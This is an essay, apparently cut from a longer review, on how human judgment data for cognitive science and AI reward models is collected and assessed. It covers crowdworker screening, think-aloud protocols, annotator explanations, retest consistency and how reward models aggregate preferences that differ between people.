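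Cheap, anonymous work has to be screened for carelessness. Hebart and colleagues removed workers if, in at least five sets of 20 trials, more than a quarter of their responses took under 0.8 seconds and more than half took under 1.1 seconds. They also removed workers whose choices followed unusually repetitive patterns or who reported more than three different ages. They fixed some of these rules in advance and adjusted others to balance data quality against the amount of data lost. They had allowed for losing 10% of their trials but lost 14.8%.

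Roads and Love put four catch trials into every 50-trial session. In these, one of the eight surrounding images was a mirror image of the central one, so an attentive participant should pick it first. A first choice scored 1, a second choice 0.5 and a miss 0. They discarded sessions that averaged below 0.5 and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. The program kept offering each session until someone scored above 0.875, which in practice meant a perfect score, and barred anyone who scored lower from further sessions. Someone clicking at random would have had about a 10% chance of getting a session into the dataset and less than a one in 4,000 chance of being invited back.

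VisAlign's filter was less even-handed. Its distractors were pictures of objects such as cups or trucks, and Lee and colleagues rejected any participant who labeled a clear one as a mammal. This catches people who guess at animals, but a participant who picked "none" for all 35 photographs would have passed and made the degraded animals look harder to recognize than they are.

The rule for choices13k was weaker still. It removed participants who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials. Someone choosing at random would pick each side about half the time, so the rule would almost never exclude them.

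### Did choices13k trade quality for size?

Random choosing matters because theorists have drawn strong conclusions from choices13k. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Science, 2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used the data to train neural networks that followed the general form of various theories of choice. They reported a new model that predicted people's choices more accurately than the existing theories.

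In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results depend on the data. They compared models trained on choices13k with models trained on choices from a laboratory study, and found signs of bias in choices13k. The clearest sign was in problems where one gamble dominates the other, meaning that for any sum of money it offers at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. Hardly anyone should prefer the worse gamble, but in choices13k the proportions of people choosing each gamble were consistently closer to 50%.

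Thomas and colleagues proposed that the online participants had chosen more randomly than the laboratory participants. They added a structured noise term to a network trained on the laboratory choices. The combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model, except those trained on choices13k itself. Much of the difference between the laboratory and online data therefore looks like noise in people's decisions. A network trained only on the online data would treat that noise as part of how people evaluate their options.

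Recruiting more participants would not remove the bias caused by people who choose at random. If a share g of participants choose by coin toss and a proportion p of the others choose the better gamble, the expected proportion of all participants choosing it is (1−g)p + g/2. With p = 0.95 and g = 0.3, this is 0.815, and a larger sample would only estimate that figure more precisely.

The drift towards 50% may have causes other than carelessness online. Participants in choices13k repeated each problem fewer times than those in the earlier competitions, in two blocks of trials rather than five. According to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, this change had no significant effect on the accuracy of its models. The payment rule may have mattered more. Participants received 10% of one randomly drawn reward as a bonus, or no bonus if that reward was negative, so a loss of $5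 and a loss of $50 had the same effect on their pay. Careful participants who noticed this had no financial reason to prefer the smaller loss, and could produce the same drift in problems made up mostly of losses.

Under either explanation, the proportions in choices13k are a doubtful guide to what people want, though a reasonable one to what online participants do under those rules. A researcher who needs both breadth and reliable proportions could re-run a few hundred of the problems in a laboratory and estimate the noise by comparing the results.

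### Pooling existing experiments

Psych-101 has more choices than all the other collections in the table combined. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled it from published data to train Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. They did not have to recruit participants, but they had to standardize the data by hand into text that a language model can read, because each experiment had its own instructions, file format and coding of responses.

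Psych-101 averages about 375 participants per experiment and 178 choices per participant. For a model that should predict behaviour in new situations, however, the number of experiments (160) may matter more than the number of choices (10.7 million), because data from thousands of people doing one task reveal little about a different one. Selection is also a problem, because the compilers needed experiments with public data for individual trials and tasks that could be translated into text. Judgments that depend on the exact look of a photograph or the timbre of a sound translate poorly. Psych-101 also inherits any flaws in the original studies, including their exclusion rules.

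### Costs other than pay

*Aligned Machine* shows that collecting judgments can be slow even when the labor would cost little. At 5 seconds each, its 2,875 judgments take four hours, worth $48 at $12 an hour, but collecting them from the public took three months. The only reward the paper describes is a summary of the participant's own answers at the end. Participants gave informed consent, and a university board reviewed the study before it began.

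Ethics review varied between datasets. The office that oversees human research at the US National Institutes of Health approved the THINGS study. VisAlign's information sheet lists ethical review as "N/A", although the participants agreed to the use of their data.

Stimuli need careful preparation before anyone can judge them. For VisAlign, Lee and colleagues wanted classes with undisputed boundaries, which ruled out everyday categories such as cars and trucks. They chose mammals, had two zoologists check the list, and inspected every test image by eye to confirm that it showed a single object. Errors can still remain after such checks. The dataset's ten classes include the rhinoceros and the kangaroo, but the instructions printed in the paper list the hippo and the pig instead. The instructions in the appendix may just be an outdated draft. If participants really saw that list, the correct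 answer for a clearly recognizable kangaroo would have been "none".

How much software work a study needs depends on its design. A web page that shows random triplets is fairly simple, and Hebart and colleagues wrote theirs in ordinary HTML and JavaScript. Active selection is harder because data collection and analysis have to alternate. In each round, Roads and Love's system divided 3,312 trials, plus catch trials, into 72 sessions, then posted each session and reposted it as needed until it had a good result. Researchers can avoid writing some of this software themselves by using frameworks such as PsyNet, an open-source Python package for online experiments in which later trials can depend on earlier answers.

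A pilot can itself be a large study. The first 1.46 million THINGS judgments served as a pilot, and the curve from them was used to set the final sample size. Because the two stages were far apart in time, the researchers also had to collect new repeated triplets to check that data quality had not changed.

Licences determine who can use the results. Lee and colleagues released VisAlign under the permissive MIT licence, but many of its photographs come from ImageNet and other collections with their own terms. A developer who wants to train a commercial model has to check the rights to both the stimuli and the answers.

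### What the designs left unmeasured

The researchers in the THINGS study asked participants to focus on the objects but otherwise left open what makes one the odd one out, to avoid imposing a criterion. One person may have grouped objects by colour, another by use and a third by where they are found, and the collection does not show which criterion each person used. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* addressed this problem for 190 of the objects by obtaining separate judgments of their contextual, perceptual and conceptual relations. Doing the same for all 1,854 objects would mean running the main collection three times.

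The study also used only one photograph of each object, so the position of "dog" on the map depends on one picture of one dog. Participants completed about 380 trials each on average, too few to draw a separate map for any individual. Of the 12,340 participants, 5,170 did not report their age, which limits comparisons between younger and older people.

The public platform is worse off in this respect. *Aligned Machine* criticizes benchmarks that rely on small groups of experts because they leave out other people's views. But to protect privacy, its system stored only choices, the type of comparison and response times, so nobody can check whether its 115 participants were more varied than a panel of experts.

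VisAlign measures people's doubt about whether they can recognize anything in a photograph much better than their doubt about which of several things it shows. Blurring or darkening a photograph mostly causes the first kind. People hesitated between two or more animals in only 8.5% of the degraded photographs in the public test set. The second kind is common in ordinary life, where a clear view of something unfamiliar can fit several descriptions.

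For each problem, the published choices13k data give the proportion of people who chose each gamble. These proportions are enough to train a model of the average participant, but they don't show whether a 60% majority comes from people who lean slightly one way or from two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Later researchers have reused ImageNet-HSJ to study the effect of context, but it doesn't record why people made their choices.

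## Recording how people solve problems

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons and then disagree on the next question. Suppose both choose machine B, which pays $21 or $23, over machine A, which usually pays $26 but has a 5% chance of losing them $1. One of them refuses any gamble that could lose money. The other picks the machine with the better worst outcome. If A's $1 loss becomes $0, the first person switches to A, which pays more on average and can no longer lose money. The second stays with B, because its worst outcome of $21 still beats A's $0. A model trained only on the original choice has no basis for predicting which of them will switch.

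Whether an answer is right or wrong doesn't reliably show how a person reached it. Some reasoning tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, and a correct answer is taken as a sign of careful thought. But when people think aloud during these tests, some give the correct answer without reflecting, and others reflect and still give the tempting one.

Process data are records of what a person does between seeing a question and answering it. Moves are the easiest kind to interpret. In the Game of 24, each button press shows an operation the player tried, but not the ones the player considered and dropped. Response times are easy to collect in almost any online task, but a long pause can mean that the person was comparing options carefully or was distracted. An eye tracker records what a person looks at and in what order. Someone who looks from a payoff to its probability is probably evaluating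 one gamble as a whole, while someone who looks back and forth between two payoffs is probably comparing the gambles feature by feature. However, eye tracking usually needs special equipment, and people can look at a number without using it.

An alternative is to log clicks, scrolling and mouse movements, which takes none of the annotators' time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, researchers did this while annotators compared chatbot responses, then tested whether language models could predict an annotator's judgments from a few earlier ones. Adding the logs lowered average accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% for judgments of harmlessness, and from 50.1% to 49.2% for helpfulness. The researchers caution that this result applies to raw event logs, and that summaries such as total reading time may work better.

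### The think-aloud method

Only speech gives researchers the content of people's thoughts directly. Early cognitive scientists used spoken reports to study how people solve chess, physics and insight problems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on such reports to develop the General Problem Solver (1961), an early computer model of human thinking.

Simon and K. Anders Ericsson later developed a theory of the method, in a 1980 article and then in the book *Protocol Analysis*. They held that people can report the information they are attending to, and that how reporting it affects their thinking depends on what they are asked to say. Saying "3 times 8" while thinking those words changes nothing. Describing a mental image of a chess position takes extra time, because the person has to find words for it, but the thoughts should still come in the same order. Explaining why a move is good can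 change the thoughts themselves, because the person has to look for reasons that might not otherwise have come to mind. Experimenters therefore ask participants not to explain their thoughts. If someone falls silent, the experimenter only reminds them to keep talking.

Most of the labour comes after the recording, when someone has to transcribe it, divide the transcript into single statements and assign each statement to a category, such as trying an operation or setting a subgoal. A second coder repeats some of the work so that the researchers can measure agreement. Because coding takes so much training and time, classic studies often had only one participant or a handful. Wurgaft and colleagues recount that the method fell out of favour in cognitive science as the field moved to large samples, although researchers in education and human-computer interaction still use it. Waterman and Newell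 proposed automatic coding as early as 1971, but the AI of the time was too limited.

### Can people report their own thinking?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using a plausible theory of why someone would act that way.

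Ericsson and Simon's theory is consistent with this result. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, and they had probably never noticed position, so a think-aloud recording would not have captured it either. This defence limits what the method can show. A recording can show which considerations a person attended to, but it can't rule out other influences on the answer. Practised steps are also missing from recordings, since an adult may see a 3 and an 8 and think of 24 without noticing any multiplication.

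Speaking might also change how people solve the problem. Fox, Ericsson and Best's *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, or about 0.06 of a standard deviation). Participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups, as the theory predicts. All forms of speaking tended to make people slower.

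Ericsson was testing his own theory in the meta-analysis. Some experimenters have found that speaking impairs face recognition and insight problem-solving. The meta-analysis also can't show whether people think in the same way when they speak, because two groups can reach equal scores by different methods, and silent participants leave no spoken record to compare. The evidence supports using thinking aloud for step-by-step problems, but it is weaker for judgments made at a glance.

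### 640 people play the Game of 24

Wurgaft and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment to date. They recruited 700 people online and asked 640 to think aloud while solving problems. The other 60 solved problems without that instruction. The researchers ranked 200 problems by difficulty, divided the ranking into ten bands, and drew one problem from each band to make each set of ten. They gave each set to 32 think-aloud participants. Participants had three minutes per problem and could keep trying after a wrong answer. Every 20 seconds, a voice detector checked whether they were speaking enough and prompted them if they were not.

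Even so, the researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the game, and another 174 because at least half of the participant's trials had already been excluded. After a few smaller exclusions, 4,947 trials from 541 people remained. Silent recordings were hard to detect because OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper, often transcribes silence as a stock phrase such as "Thank you". The researchers removed those transcripts and used a language model to check the others for relevance.

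A language model then wrote a short program for each transcript that rebuilt the player's search step by step as a graph. Its prompt included ten transcripts that the researchers had coded themselves. Software ran each program and looked for impossible steps, such as a wrong sum or an operation on a number that was no longer available. If it found any, the model had up to five attempts to correct them, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest errors.

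To test this coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They measured the distance between two graphs by counting the nodes and links that would have to change to turn one into the other, then dividing by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of links. If one coder draws 6 nodes and 5 links, and the other leaves out one node and its link, the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two humans agreed with each other. For the best three models, though, the distances from the humans' graphs overlapped considerably with the distances between the two humans' graphs. The researchers used the graphs from one of these three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it made the fewest detectable errors.

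The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code their 50 trials, or about ten minutes per trial, nearly five times as long as players took to solve a problem. Claude coded all 4,947 trials in under two hours for $74. Coding them by hand would have taken 816 hours and cost about $9,800 at $12 an hour, more than twice the total base pay of everyone who thought aloud.

Comparing the speaking players with the silent group tests whether speaking affects performance. On the same problems, silent players solved 53% and speaking players 49%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Speaking players took an average of 125 seconds and silent players 118, a statistically significant difference. With a three-minute limit, the slower pace might account for some of the unsolved problems. Speaking did not noticeably change which problems people found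 hard. Success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.83 between two groups of speaking players and at 0.79 between speaking and silent players.

### What the graphs showed

Players tried addition most often, closely followed by multiplication and subtraction, and tried division much less often. They solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others. Of the players who failed a division problem, 47% never tried dividing. From answers alone, researchers could not tell these players from those who tried division and still failed, although the players who never tried it might only need a hint. The 47% may be too high, because some players may have thought of division without mentioning it.

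People also differed in whether they worked backwards. A player who looks for a 3 and an 8 because they multiply to 24 is setting a subgoal. Only 9% of trials contained a subgoal, and 58% of players never set one. Players solved 65% of trials when they set one subgoal and 53% when they set none. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use subgoals, so better players may set them more often. The pattern was weaker or not significant in graphs made by the two other leading models, although those graphs contained more errors. This kind of finding can therefore depend on which model codes the trials. Subgoals are so rare that 50 hand-coded trials are too few to settle the question.

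Despite these differences, players' searches had a lot in common. Wurgaft and colleagues compared them with those of a program that made random legal moves and tried as many operations as the players did. The players repeated the same sequences of operations much more often than the program, especially sequences of two or three. This suggests that they shared strategies longer than a single step.

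The graphs leave out thoughts that are not operations or subgoals, such as "There has to be some multiplication here," although such a thought could explain what the player does next.

### People and models on the same 30 problems

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* covers problems that are less clear-cut than the Game of 24, which has fixed rules and a definite answer. Researchers wrote ten story problems with a definite answer, ten problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with several parties and no agreed goal. They recruited 240 people, who thought aloud while working on an average of 5.7 problems each. From the 1,365 transcripts, the researchers removed 13 with three words or fewer and six that were not in English, leaving 1,346 from 236 people. The median number of transcripts collected per problem was 45. They also collected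 one trace per problem from each of 15 open-weight language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

GPT-4.1 scored every trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present) on each of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts. Longer traces contain more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median word count.

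After this correction, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. People more often considered the situation and the others involved in it (by 22%) and assessed their own knowledge and abilities (by 7.5%). One problem was written as if the reader had a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant answered as that person and talked about their own need for timely replies, while Olmo-3-7B analysed the situation "the user described". Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the roles they adopted.

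People's failures were easier to recognise than the models'. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, whereas the models' average was only about 0.18 lower in incorrect traces. When people failed, they devoted more of their reasoning to monitoring and managing it (25%, compared with 17% when they were right), and they sometimes said they were bad at this type of problem.

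Less structure also affected the models more than it affected people. The models' average score for verifying steps was 0.76 lower on case analyses than on the more structured story problems, and their score for evaluating overall progress was 0.72 lower. The human scores were 0.16 and 0.08 lower. The researchers suggest that the models learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers.

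These comparisons are between transcribed speech and written text, and people leave out practised steps when they speak, which may explain part of the models' lead in most elements. The correctness labels are also debatable. GPT-4.1 labelled 507 human answers correct and 836 incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a problem had no verifiable solution. On those problems, "incorrect" means that GPT-4.1 rated Claude's answer above the participant's. The finding about coherence is strongest for the story problems, where the answer can be checked.

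### The price of a reason

*PERSONAJUDGE* (July 2026) has detailed figures on how long explanations take. Its 32 professional annotators made 4,200 judgments, then watched a replay of their own actions and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, assessed the responses and reached their decision. In the logs, explaining took about five times as long as judging. The true ratio is probably a little lower, because the researchers subtracted pauses of more than 30 seconds from the judgment times but used the full length of the explanations.

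The table shows what 1,000 hours of work would provide at average times of 57 seconds per judgment and 292 seconds per explanation. The last column gives the standard error of the share of people preferring one response in a pair, assuming that the judgments are spread evenly over 1,000 pairs and that people are evenly split. The bottom row assumes that hand coding takes 4.75 times as long as the speech, as it did for the Game of 24.

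| Use of 1,000 hours | Judgments | With explanations | Standard error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | 63,400 | 0 | 0.06 |
| One in ten explained | 41,900 | 4,200 | 0.08 |
| All explained | 10,300 | 10,300 | 0.16 |
| All explained and coded by hand | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0.35 |

Automatic coding brings the cost of the bottom row close to that of the row above it, but it doesn't reduce the time annotators spend. In the prediction test described above, adding explanations to an annotator's earlier judgments raised average accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness, a modest gain for six times the working time. Developers fitting an ordinary reward model gain even less, because they fit it to the choices alone.

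Speaking during the task adds much less time than explaining afterwards. It slowed the Game of 24 players by only about 6%, though counting the discarded recordings, each usable trial took roughly 37% more participant time than a silent one. But annotators who compare long texts may find it hard to read and talk at once, and talking could affect their judgment. An explanation given afterwards can't change a judgment already made, but it may be a rationalisation, as the annotator study acknowledges.

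Asking for explanations is most practical on a sample of judgments. To estimate how often annotators misread the question, a developer could ask for reasons on 300 randomly chosen judgments. This would take about 24 extra hours and give a standard error of at most 0.03. Detecting influences that annotators don't notice, such as which response came first, requires an experiment that changes the order.

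## Repeated measurements: how far people agree with each other and with themselves

Explanations are slow to collect, but asking someone the same question again takes only seconds and shows whether their answer is stable. Most datasets record only one answer per person per question, which shows how much people differ but not why.

Suppose two annotators give the same chatbot response 40 and 80 out of 100. The difference could come from four sources. The first is random error, such as a misclick or a skipped paragraph. The second is uncertainty within a person, since an unsure annotator could easily have answered 60 on another day. The third is a stable difference between people, where both annotators hold firm views that they would repeat next month. The fourth is different readings of the question, as one annotator may have rated how accurate the response was and the other how kind it was.

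When people rate the same item more than once, we can separate the variation within each person's ratings from the variation between people. Let w be the variance of one person's repeated ratings of an item, and b the variance between different people's long-run average ratings of it. The difference between two ratings by the same person has a variance of 2w, and the difference between ratings by two people has a variance of 2w + 2b. If the root-mean-square difference is 10 points for the same person and 30 points for two people, then 2w is 100 and 2w + 2b is 900, so differences between people account for eight ninths of the variance. Repeated ratings alone can't tell us whether someone's answers changed because of slips or real uncertainty, or whether they stayed the same because of a firm opinion or a consistent misreading.

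In a small example from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two language-model responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Low agreement alone would not have been enough to suggest this, because it can come from unclear instructions, poor annotator training or a subjective task, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes. The test of consistency was lenient, though, because one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

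People's ratings can differ consistently because they use the scale differently, even if their opinions are the same. Someone who gives many 5s, for example, may do so again next month out of habit. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting aesthetic judgments, scores from 1 to 5 and choices between pairs. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and each annotator's share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Individual rankings correlated better with the group's ranking when annotators chose between pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

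### The Dress

In 2015, people around the world argued about the colors of a lace dress in a poorly lit photograph. The dress was blue and black, but some people saw it as white and gold. Of the 52 observers tested in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues, 2018), 21 reported white and gold, 15 blue and black, and 16 some other combination.

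Among observers who named one of the two usual combinations, 58% saw white and gold. Ying and colleagues point out that each individual is quite adamant about what they see. A soft label of 58% therefore describes none of them, because it implies a slight lean towards white and gold. Recruiting more observers would make the 58% more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect how sure each person is.

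The usual explanation for the split is that people assume different lighting. *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?* explains that objects in shadow look bluish, so the light blue areas of the photograph could be white fabric in the shade or blue fabric in bright light. In *#TheDress*, Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) showed the photograph to 24 people from each camp. When they scrambled the image, which removed much of the lighting information, the difference between the camps shrank.

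The two camps are also less distinct than the colour names suggest. In *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*, 20% of respondents saw white and gold and 71% saw blue and black. But the colours they chose to match what they saw formed a continuous range from bluer to yellower. Averaging these matches may therefore give a colour close to what some people see, whereas an average of the names fits no one.

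### Nine benchmarks, answered again

The Dress is an extreme case, chosen because people disagree about it. Ying and colleagues looked for similar disagreement in ordinary AI benchmarks, whose developers assign each item a single correct answer. They randomly sampled 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and recruited 117 participants, who completed 2,685 trials using the answer sliders and confidence ratings described earlier. On average across the nine benchmarks, participants agreed with the published label 69.7% of the time.

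| Task | Answer options | Average answers per item | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 10 | 88% |
| BigToM (characters' beliefs and actions) | 2 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 7 | 73% |
| Irony identification | 2 | 9 | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 22 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 11 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 6 | 68% |
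| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 3 | 11 | 45% |

The 45% on Social support is somewhat better than chance. The task has three labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so random answers would match the label about a third of the time, not half the time as Ying and colleagues state. Some of the labels still look wrong. For example, the benchmark labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average.

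Rating on a slider isn't quite the same task as choosing a label, so the percentages depend on how the researchers converted ratings into labels. They used a cut-off of 50 for yes-or-no tasks, and cut-offs at a third and two thirds of the scale for Social support. Participants may draw the line elsewhere. Someone who rates a mildly kind remark at 60 counts as having answered "neutral", but might have chosen "supportive" if given the three options. If everyone finds a remark slightly ironic, and their ratings vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 20, about 40% of them will rate it below 50 and count as disagreeing with the label "ironic", although they all hold the same view.

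For questions with several sliders, the option rated highest counts as the answer. In one Social IQA item, Jan searches her house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and participants judge why she did it. Most of them rated all three options ("Be safe", "Was afraid of criminals" and "Secure") as highly likely, so a difference of a point or two may have determined which one counted as their answer.

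Sliders are better at revealing what a label leaves out. One ethical question asks how to deal with a man who often advocates his political views in public. Almost everyone rated trying to change his mind as more ethical than beating him to death or imprisoning everyone who shares his views. A multiple-choice question would have recorded near-unanimity, but most participants rated trying to change his mind only between 50 and 80 on the slider, which showed that they had reservations. Across the tasks, participants often reported high confidence in such middling ratings, which suggests that they meant "partly" rather than "I don't know".

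Some items on irony and fantasy divided people the way The Dress does, with confident answers at both ends of the scale. One was "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." Two people can understand this insult equally well and still disagree about whether it counts as ironic. Slider ratings don't show whether people disagree about what counts as irony or about what the speaker meant. In BigToM, by contrast, many of the 18% of answers that differed from the labels were presumably mistakes rather than evidence against the labels, because the questions ask what characters believe or will do, and the stories largely settle that.

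### The same person, asked again

To find out whether people agree with themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had answered the same question, or nearly the same question, more than once. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from diverse countries and backgrounds to rate chatbot responses, and linked every rating to the person who gave it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They took most of the prompts from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

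Ghafouri and colleagues used a text embedding to find similar prompts and called a person's scores for two similar prompts inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both counts include reasonable differences. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response to the same prompt, and people can reasonably like one response better than another. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in four of them. The paper's breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction.

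The other three pairs of prompts provide a cleaner test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair equivalent in meaning. The two ratings still differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. Ordinary imprecision could explain the smaller differences. If everyone had a stable view but placed the slider with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), two ratings would differ by more than 15 points about 29% of the time, but by more than 30 only about 3% of the time. Most of the large differences therefore need another explanation.

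One possible explanation is wording. Two prompts asked for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The version that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80 for harmfulness, while the one about maximising power output averaged 65. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app had almost the same average (48 and 49), but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Averaging over people cancels the individual swings on the app questions but not the shift between the reactor prompts. The app questions may also not be equivalent, since one includes the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps.

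### From inconsistency to non-attitudes

Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is one a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact results from a fault in the task or in how the person did it. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may still be unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking more carefully where preferences are constructed, and fixing the task or screening annotators where there are artifacts.

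They applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine but unsettled. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they classified as a non-attitude. Another case involved a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored at 87 and 54. They classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A response that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1. They classified this as an artifact because the 1 fits such an obvious failure, while the annotator probably had not read the response carefully when giving the 47.

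The greeting scores were clearly unstable, but that doesn't prove the annotator had no preference. Someone can be consistently indifferent to greetings without knowing which number means indifference. PRISM's ratings also come from conversations, so the same greeting may have followed different remarks or appeared beside different alternatives.

Ghafouri and colleagues' method of classification also partly determined their conclusion. They tended to count a case as a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about its content. They classified all 18 cases involving generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight involving facts, but none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They are most concerned about judgments of values, but their examples of non-attitudes in PRISM come entirely from small talk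 and factual questions. They acknowledge that they could only interpret people's behaviour, and that they could not estimate how common non-attitudes are because they examined only inconsistent cases.

Consistent answers on a retest do not prove that an annotator has the preference being measured. The annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", or may remember the earlier answer.

### What happens if developers drop inconsistent annotators

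Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how much inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict, using a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in random sets of the same number of that person's ratings. They treated a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. They then repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt and recorded whether the majority rated it as harmful, using 50 as the threshold.

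The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Its appendix supports smaller effects. Keeping only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11, and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Verdicts on borderline prompts are also the easiest to flip, and PluriHarms has an unusually large share of such prompts.

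A more basic problem is that the ratio compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose five prompts about passwords range from how to choose a strong one to how to steal one. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads ratings just as widely within other themes. This annotator's ratio is close to 1, even though the ratings follow the content exactly. Another annotator gives 100 to every prompt about passwords and 0 to every prompt about company directors. The ratio for passwords is then 0, even though this annotator reacted only to the topic. People who rate whole topics as harmful would also tend to give high ratings, which may partly explain why the study's "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful (the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65).

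Other results from the same analysis suggest that developers may gain more by examining the prompts in the worst themes than by looking for bad annotators to remove. Most annotators had average ratios below 1, so their ratings were more orderly than random sets. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between themes accounted for about half of the random variation, and differences between annotators for only about a tenth.

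### How reward models combine people who differ

Even after developers remove careless answers, a single reward model has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the other responses.

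The result follows from how the model is fitted. If we ignore a small penalty on large scores, fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. In a Borda count, each first place earns two points and each second place earns one. A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and C gets 40. B wins, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B. Fitting the usual reward model to these preferences gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

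B may well be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But developers who use this method are choosing a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Removing C, which nobody ranks first, would make A win by 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 points and C would rise to 100, so A would win with 120.

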